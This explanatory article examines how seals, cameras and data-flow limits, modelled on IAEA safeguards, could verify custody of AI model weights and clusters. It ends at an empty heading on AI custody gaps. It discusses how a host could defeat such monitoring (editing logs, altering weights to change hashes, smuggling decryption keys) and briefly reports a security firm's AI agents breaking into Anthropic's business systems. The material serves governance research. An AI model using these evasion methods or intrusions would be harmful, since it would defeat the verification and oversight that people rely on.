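# Containment and surveillance measures for model weights and AI clusters

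## What a custody claim about model weights or an AI cluster asserts

Nuclear inspectors use containment and surveillance to check that material has stayed where a state declared it. Containment consists of the walls, containers and enclosures that restrict movement and make undeclared access detectable. Surveillance is observation by cameras, sensors or people to detect undeclared movement or tampering. Inspectors also fit seals, which show whether someone has opened a closure but do not prevent it. AI governance researchers now ask whether similar measures could let one state check another's statements about its most capable AI systems.

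An AI model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. During training, software regularly saves the weights to storage as a checkpoint, so that a failed chip does not erase weeks of work. A checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single drive. Producing that file requires an AI cluster, a group of AI chips wired together to train or run models. Harack, Trager and colleagues estimated in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that the largest models of the time each needed tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

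The host is the party whose facility, chips and weights are monitored; technical papers call it the prover. The verifier is the state or agency that checks the host's claims, and inspectors are its staff. A custody claim is a statement about where weights or chips are, who can use them, or whether anything has left. Harack and colleagues plan for a host that sincerely wants to demonstrate compliance but will also cheat wherever it expects to get away with it.

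### Why a rival would want to check

A state that fears another's AI project may threaten to sabotage it, or do worse. Harack and colleagues argue that when one state pursues greater power, others gain a reason to start a preventive war before the balance shifts. They cite the strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a nation close to a decisive surprise-attack weapon may have reason to renounce it, if it can find any way to do so, before a desperate enemy strikes first. Custody matters to whether a state can renounce AI capabilities convincingly, because a government can switch off a cluster in front of inspectors and run the same weights somewhere else, and a rival who suspects this has little reason to stand down.

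Some of the demand for such tools comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and governance that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI development as it becomes automated. They worried that AI systems doing AI research could improve faster than people can understand or control them, while competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. The statement proposes no inspection scheme. But if two rivals agreed on a pace, each would want evidence that the other was keeping to it, including evidence about the custody of model weights and clusters.

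### Five different claims

A host could make any of these claims:

- The chips are where the host declared them.
- This machine runs this model.
- No more than a stated amount of data has left the site.
- The weights can run only on named hardware.
- No other copy of the weights exists anywhere.

A government could easily make one of these claims and its rival could mistake it for another, so they are worth distinguishing.

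Custody of chips is the closest AI equivalent to custody of nuclear fuel. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech version that could start immediately, in which international inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and set up cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. The cameras provide continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets an inspector rely on an earlier measurement without repeating it. A count made in March still holds in June if the cameras ran throughout and nobody carried a chip past them. The paper also discusses chips that report their own location by measuring how quickly they exchange messages with servers in known places. This works only as long as nobody extracts the secret key that the chip uses to identify itself.

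Either way, the verifier learns where the declared chips are, but nothing about what they compute or about any chips the host made in secret. The host may also object to disclosing these locations, since a military that regards its chips as part of its strength will not want an adversary to know where each one is.

To claim that a given machine runs a given model, the host needs a way to identify the model without handing it over. It can use a hash, a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change and does not reveal them. By giving the verifier a hash of the weights, the host commits to those weights. When the host later shows the verifier some weights, or lets a device that both sides trust read them inside the machine, the verifier can compute the hash again and compare. Scher and Thiergart want such a check for safety testing between states, where an obvious way to cheat is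 to submit a well-behaved model for the test and deploy a different one. One proposal is to get the hash from a report signed by the chip itself. The claim covers only one machine, so a match does not show what other machines are running.

A claim about how much data has left must specify a boundary, a period and an amount, which should be compared with the size of the weights. If less data crossed the boundary in a year than the weights occupy in their most compressed form, then a complete set did not leave in that year. The boundary has to cover physical exits as well as network links, because someone could carry the weights out on a drive. Scher and Thiergart proposed capping the speed of outgoing links to stop scattered clusters from training a model together. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other and a very slow one to the outside, enough to send out text answers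 but too slow for joint training with other sites. The same cap would limit how much data could leave in a given period, and so would slow the theft of weights by an amount that depends on the permitted rate.

To support a claim that weights can run only on named hardware, a host can encrypt them and keep the decryption key only inside certain chips. A stolen file is then unreadable, so the host can lose one without breaking the claim. But the key is also data, typically a few dozen bytes, and is much easier to smuggle out than two terabytes of weights. The weights also existed in readable form at some point, unless the training hardware itself encrypted them. The claim therefore holds only if no second key and no readable copy exist anywhere, which is a smaller version of the last claim on the list.

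### Why the absence of other copies is the hardest to show

The statement that no other copy of the weights exists anywhere is a uniqueness claim. Such a claim is harder to verify for weights than for nuclear fuel. If a state declares that a storage pond holds 100 spent fuel assemblies and someone removes one, an inspector who counts them will find only 99. The missing assembly is also a heavy, radioactive object that must still be somewhere.

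Copying a two-terabyte checkpoint leaves the original's size and hash unchanged, so an inspector cannot tell from examining the original whether a copy exists. The storage system may have logged the read, but the host runs that system and can edit the log.

Searching for the second copy by its hash would not help much either. If its holder changes a single weight slightly, the model behaves as before but the hash is completely different. If the holder encrypts the copy, it looks like random data. Even an inspector with the right to open every drive in the country, which no state would grant, could still miss it.

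The general problem is older than AI. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can show it has a capability by using it, whereas a state that lacks the capability has to assemble a large and varied body of evidence before anyone believes it. They describe three ways verifiers cope with this uneven burden of proof, each of which helps less with weights than with chips.

Verifiers build their work around declarations because a declared site or object is a concrete thing to check. This works for the declared copy of the weights, but a rival would worry about a copy missing from the declaration.

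They also look for omissions and inconsistencies. An undeclared cluster can be detected through its power use, chips and cooling, but an undeclared copy of the weights stored on a shelf shows none of these signs. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work for a wide range of claims. These may be the best chance of finding hidden copies, although they depend on someone who knows being willing to speak.

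Finally, verifiers exploit scarcity. If a host has a known number of chips and can account for nearly all of their working hours, the remaining hours limit what it could be doing in secret, though Harack and colleagues add that secret chip production would raise that limit. Copies of weights have no known total to check against, because making another takes almost no resources and uses up no stock. Chip accounting helps indirectly, since a hidden copy of a large model is of limited use to a state with nothing to run it on, but it is not evidence that no copy exists. Harack and colleagues judge it "extremely difficult" to demonstrate credibly that nobody has copied data used in AI development. They were not writing about weights there, but weights are also data, and there is no obvious reason they would be easier.

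The remaining option is to watch the weights from the beginning. If inspectors close off a cluster on a particular day and their containment is perfect from then on, they know that no copy has left since, but not whether any left earlier. Even one earlier copy matters, because whoever holds it can make a thousand more without going near the site. Containment can therefore keep the number of outside copies constant only if that number is zero, and anyone can be sure of that only before the weights exist.

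A uniqueness claim therefore requires unbroken containment from the moment of training. Containment must cover the cluster's memory, every checkpoint and backup, and each machine that later serves the model to users, since ordinary deployment copies the weights. If a camera fails at a fuel pond, inspectors can go back and count the assemblies, but they have no equivalent check after a lapse in the containment of weights. Companies trained today's leading models without a foreign inspector present, so it is already too late to establish uniqueness for those models.

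A verifier might settle for less than certainty. Harack and colleagues quote US Secretary of State George Shultz, who testified about a missile treaty in 1988 that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" but still defended the treaty. States also accepted the Biological Weapons Convention with no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. A rival could tolerate more or less doubt about a hidden copy depending on what the model can do and how many chips it needs to do it.

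Custody of published weights ends with the first download, so a state can no longer claim it, though it can still make claims about its chips. Anyone may hold a copy of the weights, and Harack and colleagues note that people can run and modify large published models on widely available consumer hardware, at a cost of thousands of dollars for small jobs.

### What custody claims rest on today

Two incidents that became public in October 2026 show how much an outsider can currently learn about the custody of a leading company's weights.

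On September 30, a security team sweeping a conference room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices found a recording device plugged into the back of a television and hidden with toilet paper, according to Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), citing the criminal complaint, reports that the room had no camera when the device was planted. Footage from elsewhere in the offices showed the engineer near the room half a dozen times in September, though the engineer was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera, which allegedly recorded the engineer returning to look behind the television. Forlini dates that visit to October 5, during the period when OpenAI says it restricted the engineer's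 access to parts of the office.

OpenAI said that "at this time" it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or exfiltrated the weights. OpenAI was describing what an investigation had found so far, which is weaker than saying the weights never left its custody. In October neither the company nor the FBI had found evidence that anything had leaked, but by late November prosecutors were alleging that the engineer had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that on December 3 prosecutors were asking a judge to revoke the engineer's release on a $1 million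 bond.

The other incident was an intrusion into Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had found paths into the company's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) adds that the agents went in through third-party software. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached some data, including meeting notes, pay details and Slack messages, according to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026). The company said its own monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. It also said nobody had accessed model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

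That denial may well be true, since a company can store its weights separately from its sales records. Cathedral, as the intruder, could confirm part of it, but only as to what its own agents took, not what anyone who used the same path earlier might have taken. In both cases, the company that held the weights was the one that said they were safe. A foreign government had no seal to examine and no outside record to check that statement against. In the OpenAI case it could also consult the FBI, but the FBI is an agency of the state whose claims the foreign government would want to check.

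## Seals and cameras of the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert declared nuclear material to weapons. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements with it, which give its inspectors their right of access, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency's main method is accountancy, in which inspectors count and measure the material and compare the result with the state's records. They cannot stay to watch the material afterwards, so they leave seals and cameras in buildings that belong to the state they are checking.

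### The life of one sealed container

When a fuel plant declares a container of uranium oxide powder, inspectors first have to establish what is in it. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes how. Inspectors can weigh the container and count the neutrons or gamma rays it emits, which gives the amount of nuclear material to within a few percent. For a more exact figure, they send a sample to a laboratory, where the error is typically below 1%.

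Repeating all this at every visit would be slow and disrupt the plant's work, so the inspector seals the container. For more than half a century the usual device has been the metal cup seal, a copper and brass capsule no larger than a coin. The inspector threads a wire through the container's closure, secures both ends inside the capsule and snaps on the cap. To open the container, someone then has to get past the wire or the capsule.

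Each seal has a number, but the agency relies on a pattern inside the seal to confirm its identity. Before issuing a seal, staff scratch the inner surface, add a blob of solder and photograph the result. The pattern is random and hard to reproduce, and nobody can see it without opening the capsule.

Months or years later, an inspector examines the wire and the container for damage, cuts the wire, fits a new seal and takes the old one back to Vienna. Staff there open it and compare the marks with the photograph. If the marks match and nothing looks disturbed, the agency concludes that the container stayed shut and the original measurement is still valid. One measurement can remain valid for decades if each successive seal passes this check.

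An intact seal is evidence only that nobody opened the container between two dates. It provides no evidence about material that the state never declared, and it reveals nothing new about the contents, which suits a host with secrets to keep. A rival government has to trust that the inspectors measured the right thing and that the staff in Vienna compared the marks honestly, but it does not have to trust the host's records of who opened what. After a long absence, inspectors start by checking the seals. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said the first goal of any visit to Iran would be to check whether seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any material was missing.

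### A supporting role in law

Under the legal texts, seals and cameras supplement accountancy. Richter's *Containment and Surveillance* describes the agreement that covers the European Union's non-nuclear-weapon states. This agreement follows the agency's standard text for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article 74 lets the agency use containment and surveillance in its inspections. Article 75 lets it apply its own seals and install its own cameras, but only where the parties have agreed to this in detailed annexes called subsidiary arrangements. Article 81 lists the degree of containment among the factors that determine how often and how intensively the agency inspects.

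Richter reads these provisions as giving the devices a supporting role, which is to register anomalies while inspectors are away. A broken seal is therefore a reason to check again, but inspectors need the material accounts to determine whether anything is missing.

The negotiators wrote these rules when inspectors could reach most of the material. Since then, as Richter points out, much of it has gone into shielded pipework or thick-walled casks that nobody plans to open for stocktaking, and commercial plants have grown so large that inspectors can detect less by measurement alone. The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan can recover eight tonnes of plutonium a year. A measurement error of half a percent on that amount is 40 kilograms, and the agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors at such plants therefore rely heavily on the supporting measures.

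### What each new seal fixed

The metal cup seal came from the US Internal Revenue Service, according to Richter. The agency was using it by the autumn of 1966, and Brookhaven National Laboratory later strengthened it with solder. Its main drawback is that an inspector cannot confirm its identity on site and must wait for the agency to examine it in Vienna. Heidi Smartt, an engineer who worked on a possible successor at Sandia National Laboratories, told Nuclear Engineering International that the material costs perhaps a dollar but that examining the returned seals takes about two members of staff. She also called the examination relatively subjective, since people have to handle each seal and judge whether anything about it worries them.

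Inspectors can check the COBRA seal on site. Instead of a wire, it uses a cable of many optical fibers, and closing the seal cuts some of them at random. When the inspector shines a light through the cable, the intact fibers form a pattern of bright points unique to that seal. A camera records the pattern at installation and again at each inspection. The IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* reports that the agency uses about 2,000 a year, typically alongside metal seals. Each COBRA seal costs around $100.

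Electronic seals record when they were opened, which an inspector cannot tell from a cut wire or an altered pattern. They send pulses of light around a fiber loop at short intervals and store the date, time and duration of every opening in encrypted memory. The operator can open and close the loop without an inspector present, and the agency later compares the log with what the operator declared, so these seals are practical for containers that the plant needs to use. They can cost a few thousand dollars and run on batteries. The model that the agency adopted in the 2000s lasts three years on a set, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013). The agency has begun replacing that model, and by mid-2025 the newer type was in use at eight facilities in four states.

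The Field Verifiable Passive Seal is meant to be as simple as the metal cup seal while letting inspectors check it on site. It is made of aluminum and polycarbonate and needs no battery, tools or maintenance. According to Wagman's *Small device, big effect*, the inspector takes three reference photographs with a special reader when attaching the seal, then photographs it again on the next visit and compares the images. Tampering should be obvious on the spot. The agency planned to expand the seal's use from 2023 and is still phasing out the metal seal.

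Smartt and her colleagues at Sandia tried to eliminate the need for judgment. Their prototype contains a chemical that turns permanently brown when damage lets in oxygen, so an inspector would see a stain without having to search for scratches.

A good seal is of little use if someone can enter the container from the back. Sandia's teaching slides from 2013 said that containers still received too little attention, partly because the plants, not the agency, specify them. The slides include the question "How do you verify a container you don't own?" One answer is to identify the container by its own irregularities. With laser mapping, inspectors scan the weld that closes a cask and scan it again later to check for changes in the surface. They used this on spent fuel casks in Canada in 2024. Another system spreads a curtain of laser light around a storage area and detects anything that crosses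 it, so inspectors don't have to seal every cask separately.

### Cameras that run without the host's help

The agency had no cameras in its first decade. By early 1976 it had about 60 optical systems, most of which used film, and Richter says inspectors sometimes had to develop the film in their hotel bathtubs.

The IAEA's current cameras are designed for rooms that the inspected party controls. Each camera has a tamper-indicating housing. Inside it, a further protected core holds the sensor and cryptographic keys and actively monitors for interference. A long-lasting battery keeps the camera recording if the plant's power fails or someone switches it off.

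Each image is authenticated and encrypted. Authentication lets the agency confirm that an image came from a particular camera and that nobody has altered, deleted or replayed it. Encryption keeps outsiders from seeing inside the plant, which matters mainly to the host. An authenticated image can still show a staged scene, so inspectors also have to consider where the camera stands and who can reach it.

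Cameras take still pictures at intervals from one second to ten minutes or more. According to Sandia's slides, the interval must be shorter than the fastest possible removal of the material, and any movement should appear in two images so that the reviewer can tell which way the item went. In a store where someone would need to bring in a crane to remove the material, a picture every few minutes is enough. Software then marks the images that contain movement. By mid-2025 the agency had authorized deep learning for this review at seven facilities in Canada.

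At many sites the data go straight to the agency's offices, which saves inspectors trips and gives early warning when equipment is deteriorating. Remote transmission has also helped the agency maintain continuity of knowledge in Ukraine, where the war has restricted inspectors' access to some facilities.

In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA annual report for 2024 lists 1,359 cameras at 231 facilities in 33 states, plus another 411 that the agency shares with the state or regional authorities that own them. It also reports remote transmission from 167 facilities and about 25,800 seals verified. For 2023 the IAEA reported 1,376 cameras and 26,000 seals. The seal figures count checks made during the year, so they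 do not show how many seals are in place at any one time.

The rule about picture intervals implies that cameras would help detect the removal of chip racks from an AI cluster, since moving a rack takes people and a trolley, which a camera at the door would catch. Cameras would help less with model weights, because a drive that can hold a two-terabyte checkpoint fits in a pocket and a copy sent through a cable isn't visible at all. According to Sandia's slides, cameras work best in storage areas where the operator does little that could look like a removal. A working cluster is harder to watch because technicians regularly carry failed parts out and new ones in.

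### When a device fails

Cameras break and seals get damaged by accident. This is a nuisance when the item is easy to measure, but it can be a serious problem for a cask of spent fuel, because the operator may have to move the cask back to a pond or a shielded cell before anyone can examine the fuel. For items that are hard to measure, the agency uses two devices that work on different principles, so that no single fault or act of tampering defeats both. It might pair a metal seal with a COBRA seal, or a seal with a camera. In the year to June 2025, it approved such a dual system for a dry storage facility in Brazil.

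The IAEA reports that its digital cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems were available more than 99.9% of the time, measured as failures per use. At one failure in a thousand uses, two devices that fail independently would both fail about once in a million uses. The gain from the second device disappears if a single fire can destroy both. The figure also covers only breakdowns, so it does not measure the chance of failure when a state chooses its moment to cheat.

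If one device fails, the other preserves the record. If both fail, inspectors can no longer rely on the earlier measurement and have to measure the material again. This may take a good deal of money and time, but it restores their knowledge of the material.

After a similar lapse at an AI cluster, inspectors could recount the chips and recompute the hash of the weights, but both results would be the same even if someone had copied the weights in the meantime.

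The closest a verifier can come to remeasuring how much data has left is to calculate an upper limit. Suppose the monitor on an outgoing link stops working for an hour, and the link physically cannot carry more than 100 megabits per second. At most 45 gigabytes could have left through it, about 2% of a two-terabyte checkpoint. The verifier could add that amount to the running total and continue monitoring. This works because the link's capacity limits the flow of data even when the monitor fails, whereas no such limit applies to what someone could have carried through an unwatched door in the same hour.

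The host could also pay to train a new model under unbroken observation, but any stray copy of the old model would still work as well as before. Nuclear inspectors use a second device to avoid an expensive measurement. With weights, there may be no such measurement to make if the devices fail, so the case for independent devices is stronger, and inspectors may need more than two.

### Guarding against a thief and against an owner

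Johnston and Maerli (2003) argued in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, published in *Disarmament Diplomacy*, that the agency had too readily adopted equipment built for domestic security. The metal seal, which originated in the US tax service, illustrates their complaint. Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that tested security devices for weaknesses, and Morten Bremer Maerli was a researcher at the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs.

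In domestic security, a state protects its own material against thieves, spies and saboteurs. It owns the building, employs guards who can respond to an alarm within minutes, and can keep its methods secret. The adversary is usually one person or a small group with modest means, and any insider involved is betraying the employer.

Under a treaty, the state that owns the building is the party likely to cheat. The cameras hang on its walls, and its staff may spend months alone with the equipment. For legitimate reasons of safety and secrecy, it can insist on understanding and approving every device before inspectors bring it in, so inspectors cannot hide the design from it. Johnston and Maerli estimate that the state has a million to a billion times the resources of an individual or small group. The people who help it cheat are obeying orders and have little to fear if they are caught. Evidence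 of a violation may emerge only months later.

They concluded that equipment adequate for the first situation may well be inadequate for the second. Their examples included the metal cup seal and an electronic seal called the T-1. Staff at US national laboratories said they had modified both seals before the agency used them, but Johnston's team examined the seals and found the changes very minor. The two authors were even more critical of proposals to use the security fences at Russian nuclear sites for treaty monitoring, because the Russians under inspection owned the fences.

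Testers have defeated many seals in vulnerability tests. Johnston and Maerli judged that the seals of 2003 did not generally provide the security the agency seemed to need, and they described protecting cameras inside a host's building as a largely unsolved problem. They did not think these weaknesses made the system useless, because it relies on detecting interference, which inspectors can do without secrecy if they use the right devices correctly.

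The agency has since changed much of its equipment. It published its own requirements for a new passive seal, including better tamper indication and identifying marks that are harder to copy, which led to the Field Verifiable Passive Seal. Its cameras now have several layers of physical and cryptographic protection. These changes do more to address the criticism that the agency used borrowed hardware than the problem that the walls belong to the owner, which no seal redesign can remove. The 411 shared cameras also pose a problem because a state or regional authority owns them. The newer cameras reduce this problem somewhat by providing separate data channels, so each party can keep its own set of images.

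A seal's good record against thieves is weak evidence that it would hold against a state, though this does not prove that any particular seal would fail. The same reasoning applies to security at AI companies. OpenAI put a camera in its conference room in 2026 to guard against a disloyal employee. Access badges, encrypted storage and guards at a data center serve a similar purpose, and they can do so very well while giving a foreign government almost no information. If the host holds the encryption keys, encryption protects the weights from a burglar but does not restrict the host. Enclosures for AI hardware that are meant to convince a rival would have to withstand tampering by the company that operates them and the government behind it.

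An owner can also end the monitoring openly by removing the seals and cameras, as both Iran and North Korea have done.

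## Iran and North Korea after seals and cameras were removed

Iran's nuclear monitoring came apart in stages over more than four years. North Korea ended its own in about ten days, in December 2002.

Two agreements governed inspections in Iran. Iran's safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers nuclear material. The 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, also let inspectors monitor the equipment for making that material, above all centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors could check Iran's declared stocks of centrifuge parts and watch the workshops that made them. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to abandon its commitments.

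### Recordings that stayed in Iran

On February 23, 2021, Iran stopped applying the deal altogether. Two days earlier, Grossi had negotiated a stopgap, which he described in a report to the agency's board, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2021). The cameras and other devices would keep running for up to three months, but the data would stay in Iran under seal. If Iran returned to the deal, the agency could use the data to fill in what it had missed. According to a follow-up IAEA report (2021), from September the storage media carried both the agency's seal and that of Iran's atomic energy organization, so neither side could open them without the other finding out.

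In May the two sides extended the arrangement by a month. Four days later, Iran wrote that it had decided against an extension but would not erase the data for up to a month. When that month ended, Iran stopped answering the agency's letters, and inspectors had only informal indications that the cameras were still recording.

Equipment that does not transmit to Vienna needs servicing every three months. In late August that period ended with no visit arranged, and in early September the IAEA told its board that its already declining confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had fallen significantly further. Iran then agreed to let inspectors service the equipment.

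During this period inspectors still visited the enrichment plants regularly, but they could no longer get daily access on request. They counted the cascades, which are linked groups of centrifuges, and verified enriched uranium after Iran removed it from the centrifuges. They had no current information on how many centrifuges and parts Iran was making, or on its heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. Any evidence on those was in sealed storage that Iran controlled.

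### The missing footage from Karaj

On June 23, 2021, an apparent attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged a workshop at Karaj. Iran made rotor tubes there, the cylinders that spin inside a centrifuge, and bellows, the flexible joints between sections of tube. Iran took down the agency's four cameras at the workshop, and inspectors did not see them until September 4. One camera was in pieces, one was badly damaged and two looked intact. Inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed the media without examining them. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing from its remains.

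An Iranian official said the attack had destroyed the camera's memory, according to Press TV's *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021). Business Recorder reported that Grossi said he doubted the footage was really missing. Neither the agency nor Iran could prove whether Iran was withholding the recording.

The IAEA had insisted that new cameras be running before Iran resumed production, but they were not installed until the end of the year. Under the agreement that the IAEA (2021) reported in December, Iranian security and judicial officials could first analyze a sample camera. The agency later said it could not be certain that Iran had made nothing there in the meantime. The Institute for Science and International Security (2022), a research group in Washington, warned that the agency might be unable to determine whether Iran had diverted centrifuge components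 during that period.

This was the first loss the agency could not fully repair. In June 2022, Grossi reported in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* that, because of the lost data, the agency could not recover full continuity of knowledge about rotor tubes and bellows made since February 2021. The agency could still have used the surviving recordings to check whether Iran's eventual declarations were consistent with everything else it knew. That check gives weaker assurance, because a declaration can match all the available footage and still omit what a workshop made off camera.

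### Why the agency could not restore the centrifuge count

On June 8, 2022, Iran told the agency to remove the monitoring equipment that went beyond Iran's basic safeguards obligations. Over the next three days, inspectors removed 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at the heavy water plant. They put the equipment and its recordings under agency seals and left them in Iran.

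Grossi said that if the cameras were put back within three to four weeks and the stored recordings stayed sealed, the IAEA might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the data. He said a longer interruption would require much more stringent measures.

By September 2022, 12 weeks had passed, and Grossi wrote in that month's IAEA report that a recovery would now require Iran to hand over all its records for the unmonitored period. The agency would have to check them for consistency, apply extra inspections, and establish that the recordings from before June were complete and accurate. Even if all this succeeded, "considerable challenges would remain" in reconciling Iran's declared centrifuges and heavy water with the situation before February 2021.

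To work out how many rotors Iran has today, inspectors need to know how many it had on some earlier date and how many it has made and used up since. Cameras in the workshops had recorded production, and cameras in the stores had recorded withdrawals. Without them, inspectors have to rely on Iran's word for both numbers. A workshop can make only so many rotors in three weeks, so a short gap in recording leaves little uncertainty, but over several years the maximum Iran could have made becomes too high to be a useful limit. Counting the centrifuges that Iran chooses to show would not reveal how many it had kept back.

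In the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Grossi wrote that "it will not be possible to restore" continuity of knowledge about Iran's inventories of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, heavy water, and uranium ore concentrate. Inspectors knew that Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed at its three declared enrichment plants just before the strikes of June 2025, but not how many others it had.

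Inspectors could still track Iran's enriched uranium, because the safeguards agreement gave them access to it. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade, grew from an estimated 55.6 kilograms in August 2022 to 440.9 kilograms in June 2025. The agency therefore had a good idea of how much of this uranium Iran had, but a poor idea of how many centrifuges Iran could use to enrich it further.

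### Uranium that nobody has checked since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities from June 13 to 24, 2025, and the United States joined the attacks. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had visited the underground enrichment plant at Fordow on June 10 and the pilot plant at Natanz on June 11. The agency halted its work when the attacks began and later withdrew all its inspectors for their safety. On July 2, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

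The agency's last figures were therefore recent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). But on the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister wrote that the country would take "special measures" to protect its equipment and material. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer. More than a year later, Iran still had not said what had happened to the uranium, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

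In September 2025 the IAEA reported that it had also lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's inventories of low- and high-enriched uranium. It said this loss "urgently needs to be addressed", whereas it had given up on restoring the centrifuge record. If Iran shows inspectors the uranium, they can measure it again and compare the result with the June 2025 figure. A shortfall would be harder to interpret, because Iran could say the rest was buried under rubble.

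The strikes may have made the centrifuge record even harder to reconstruct. They hit a building at the Tehran Research Center and a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan. In 2022, inspectors had left sealed cameras and recordings at the Tehran center and at two Isfahan workshops. If they were still there, the strikes may have destroyed some of them.

In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran declared the agreement void on November 20. By then the agency was relying heavily on commercial satellite images. In February 2026 it reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28.

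By June 2026 the IAEA could not verify the size of Iran's uranium stockpile, its centrifuge inventory or whether it had stopped enriching. During the reporting period, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Iran had not let them into the Tehran Research Reactor or other facilities that the 2025 strikes had left untouched, so bomb damage cannot fully explain the lack of access. Iran had told the agency in February that attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

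Little changed in the following months. The UK government (2026) said in September that Iran had given inspectors no access to any nuclear facility in the next reporting period. Grossi told the board in November that the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at Bushehr. His November 13 report discussed another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared on June 12, 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it on June 13, the day the bombing began. The agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

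Grossi asked Iran for "incremental steps" toward access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran said talks on monitoring could not go ahead while it faced military threats, the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle remained, Murphy reported.

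### North Korea cuts the seals in front of inspectors

From 1994 the IAEA kept inspectors at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex to check that its reactors and related plants stayed frozen, as the country had agreed with the United States. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records almost day by day how this ended. On December 12, 2002, North Korea asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras, and warned that it would otherwise act alone. On December 21 the inspectors reported that North Korea had cut most of the seals at a small reactor. The next day it cut the seals on a pond holding more than 8,000 spent fuel rods. By December 24 it had also disabled the monitoring at the reprocessing plant, which can extract plutonium from such rods.

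Inspectors watched as North Korean staff covered the cameras and turned them to the wall, according to an IAEA account of the inspectors' return. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, announced the breach at the pond the same day in an IAEA press release (2002). North Korea then ordered the inspectors out, and the last two were due to leave on December 31.

The inspectors took with them all the metal seals that the North Koreans had cut and the recordings from all 15 cameras. The agency therefore knew almost to the hour when its monitoring record ended, and it held the evidence up to that point. In Iran, it knew when the cameras had stopped but had to leave the recordings behind.

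The agency detected the removal promptly but had no way to stop what followed. On December 30 ElBaradei reported that the agency could no longer verify that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material. To restore its knowledge, the agency would have to reinstall the devices and measure the material again, which required North Korea's consent. An IAEA report (2012) describes two periods without any safeguards in the country, from the end of 2002 to July 2007 and from April 2009 onward. North Korea announced nuclear tests in October 2006 and May 2009, one in each period.

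The agency now monitors North Korea remotely. In August 2026 it identified a new enrichment building at Yongbyon by comparing satellite images with photographs in North Korean state media (ExchangeMonitor, *IAEA: North Korea builds new uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon*, 2026). Grossi told reporters in April that the country had an estimated few dozen warheads (Euronews, 2026).

### What similar gaps would mean for AI custody

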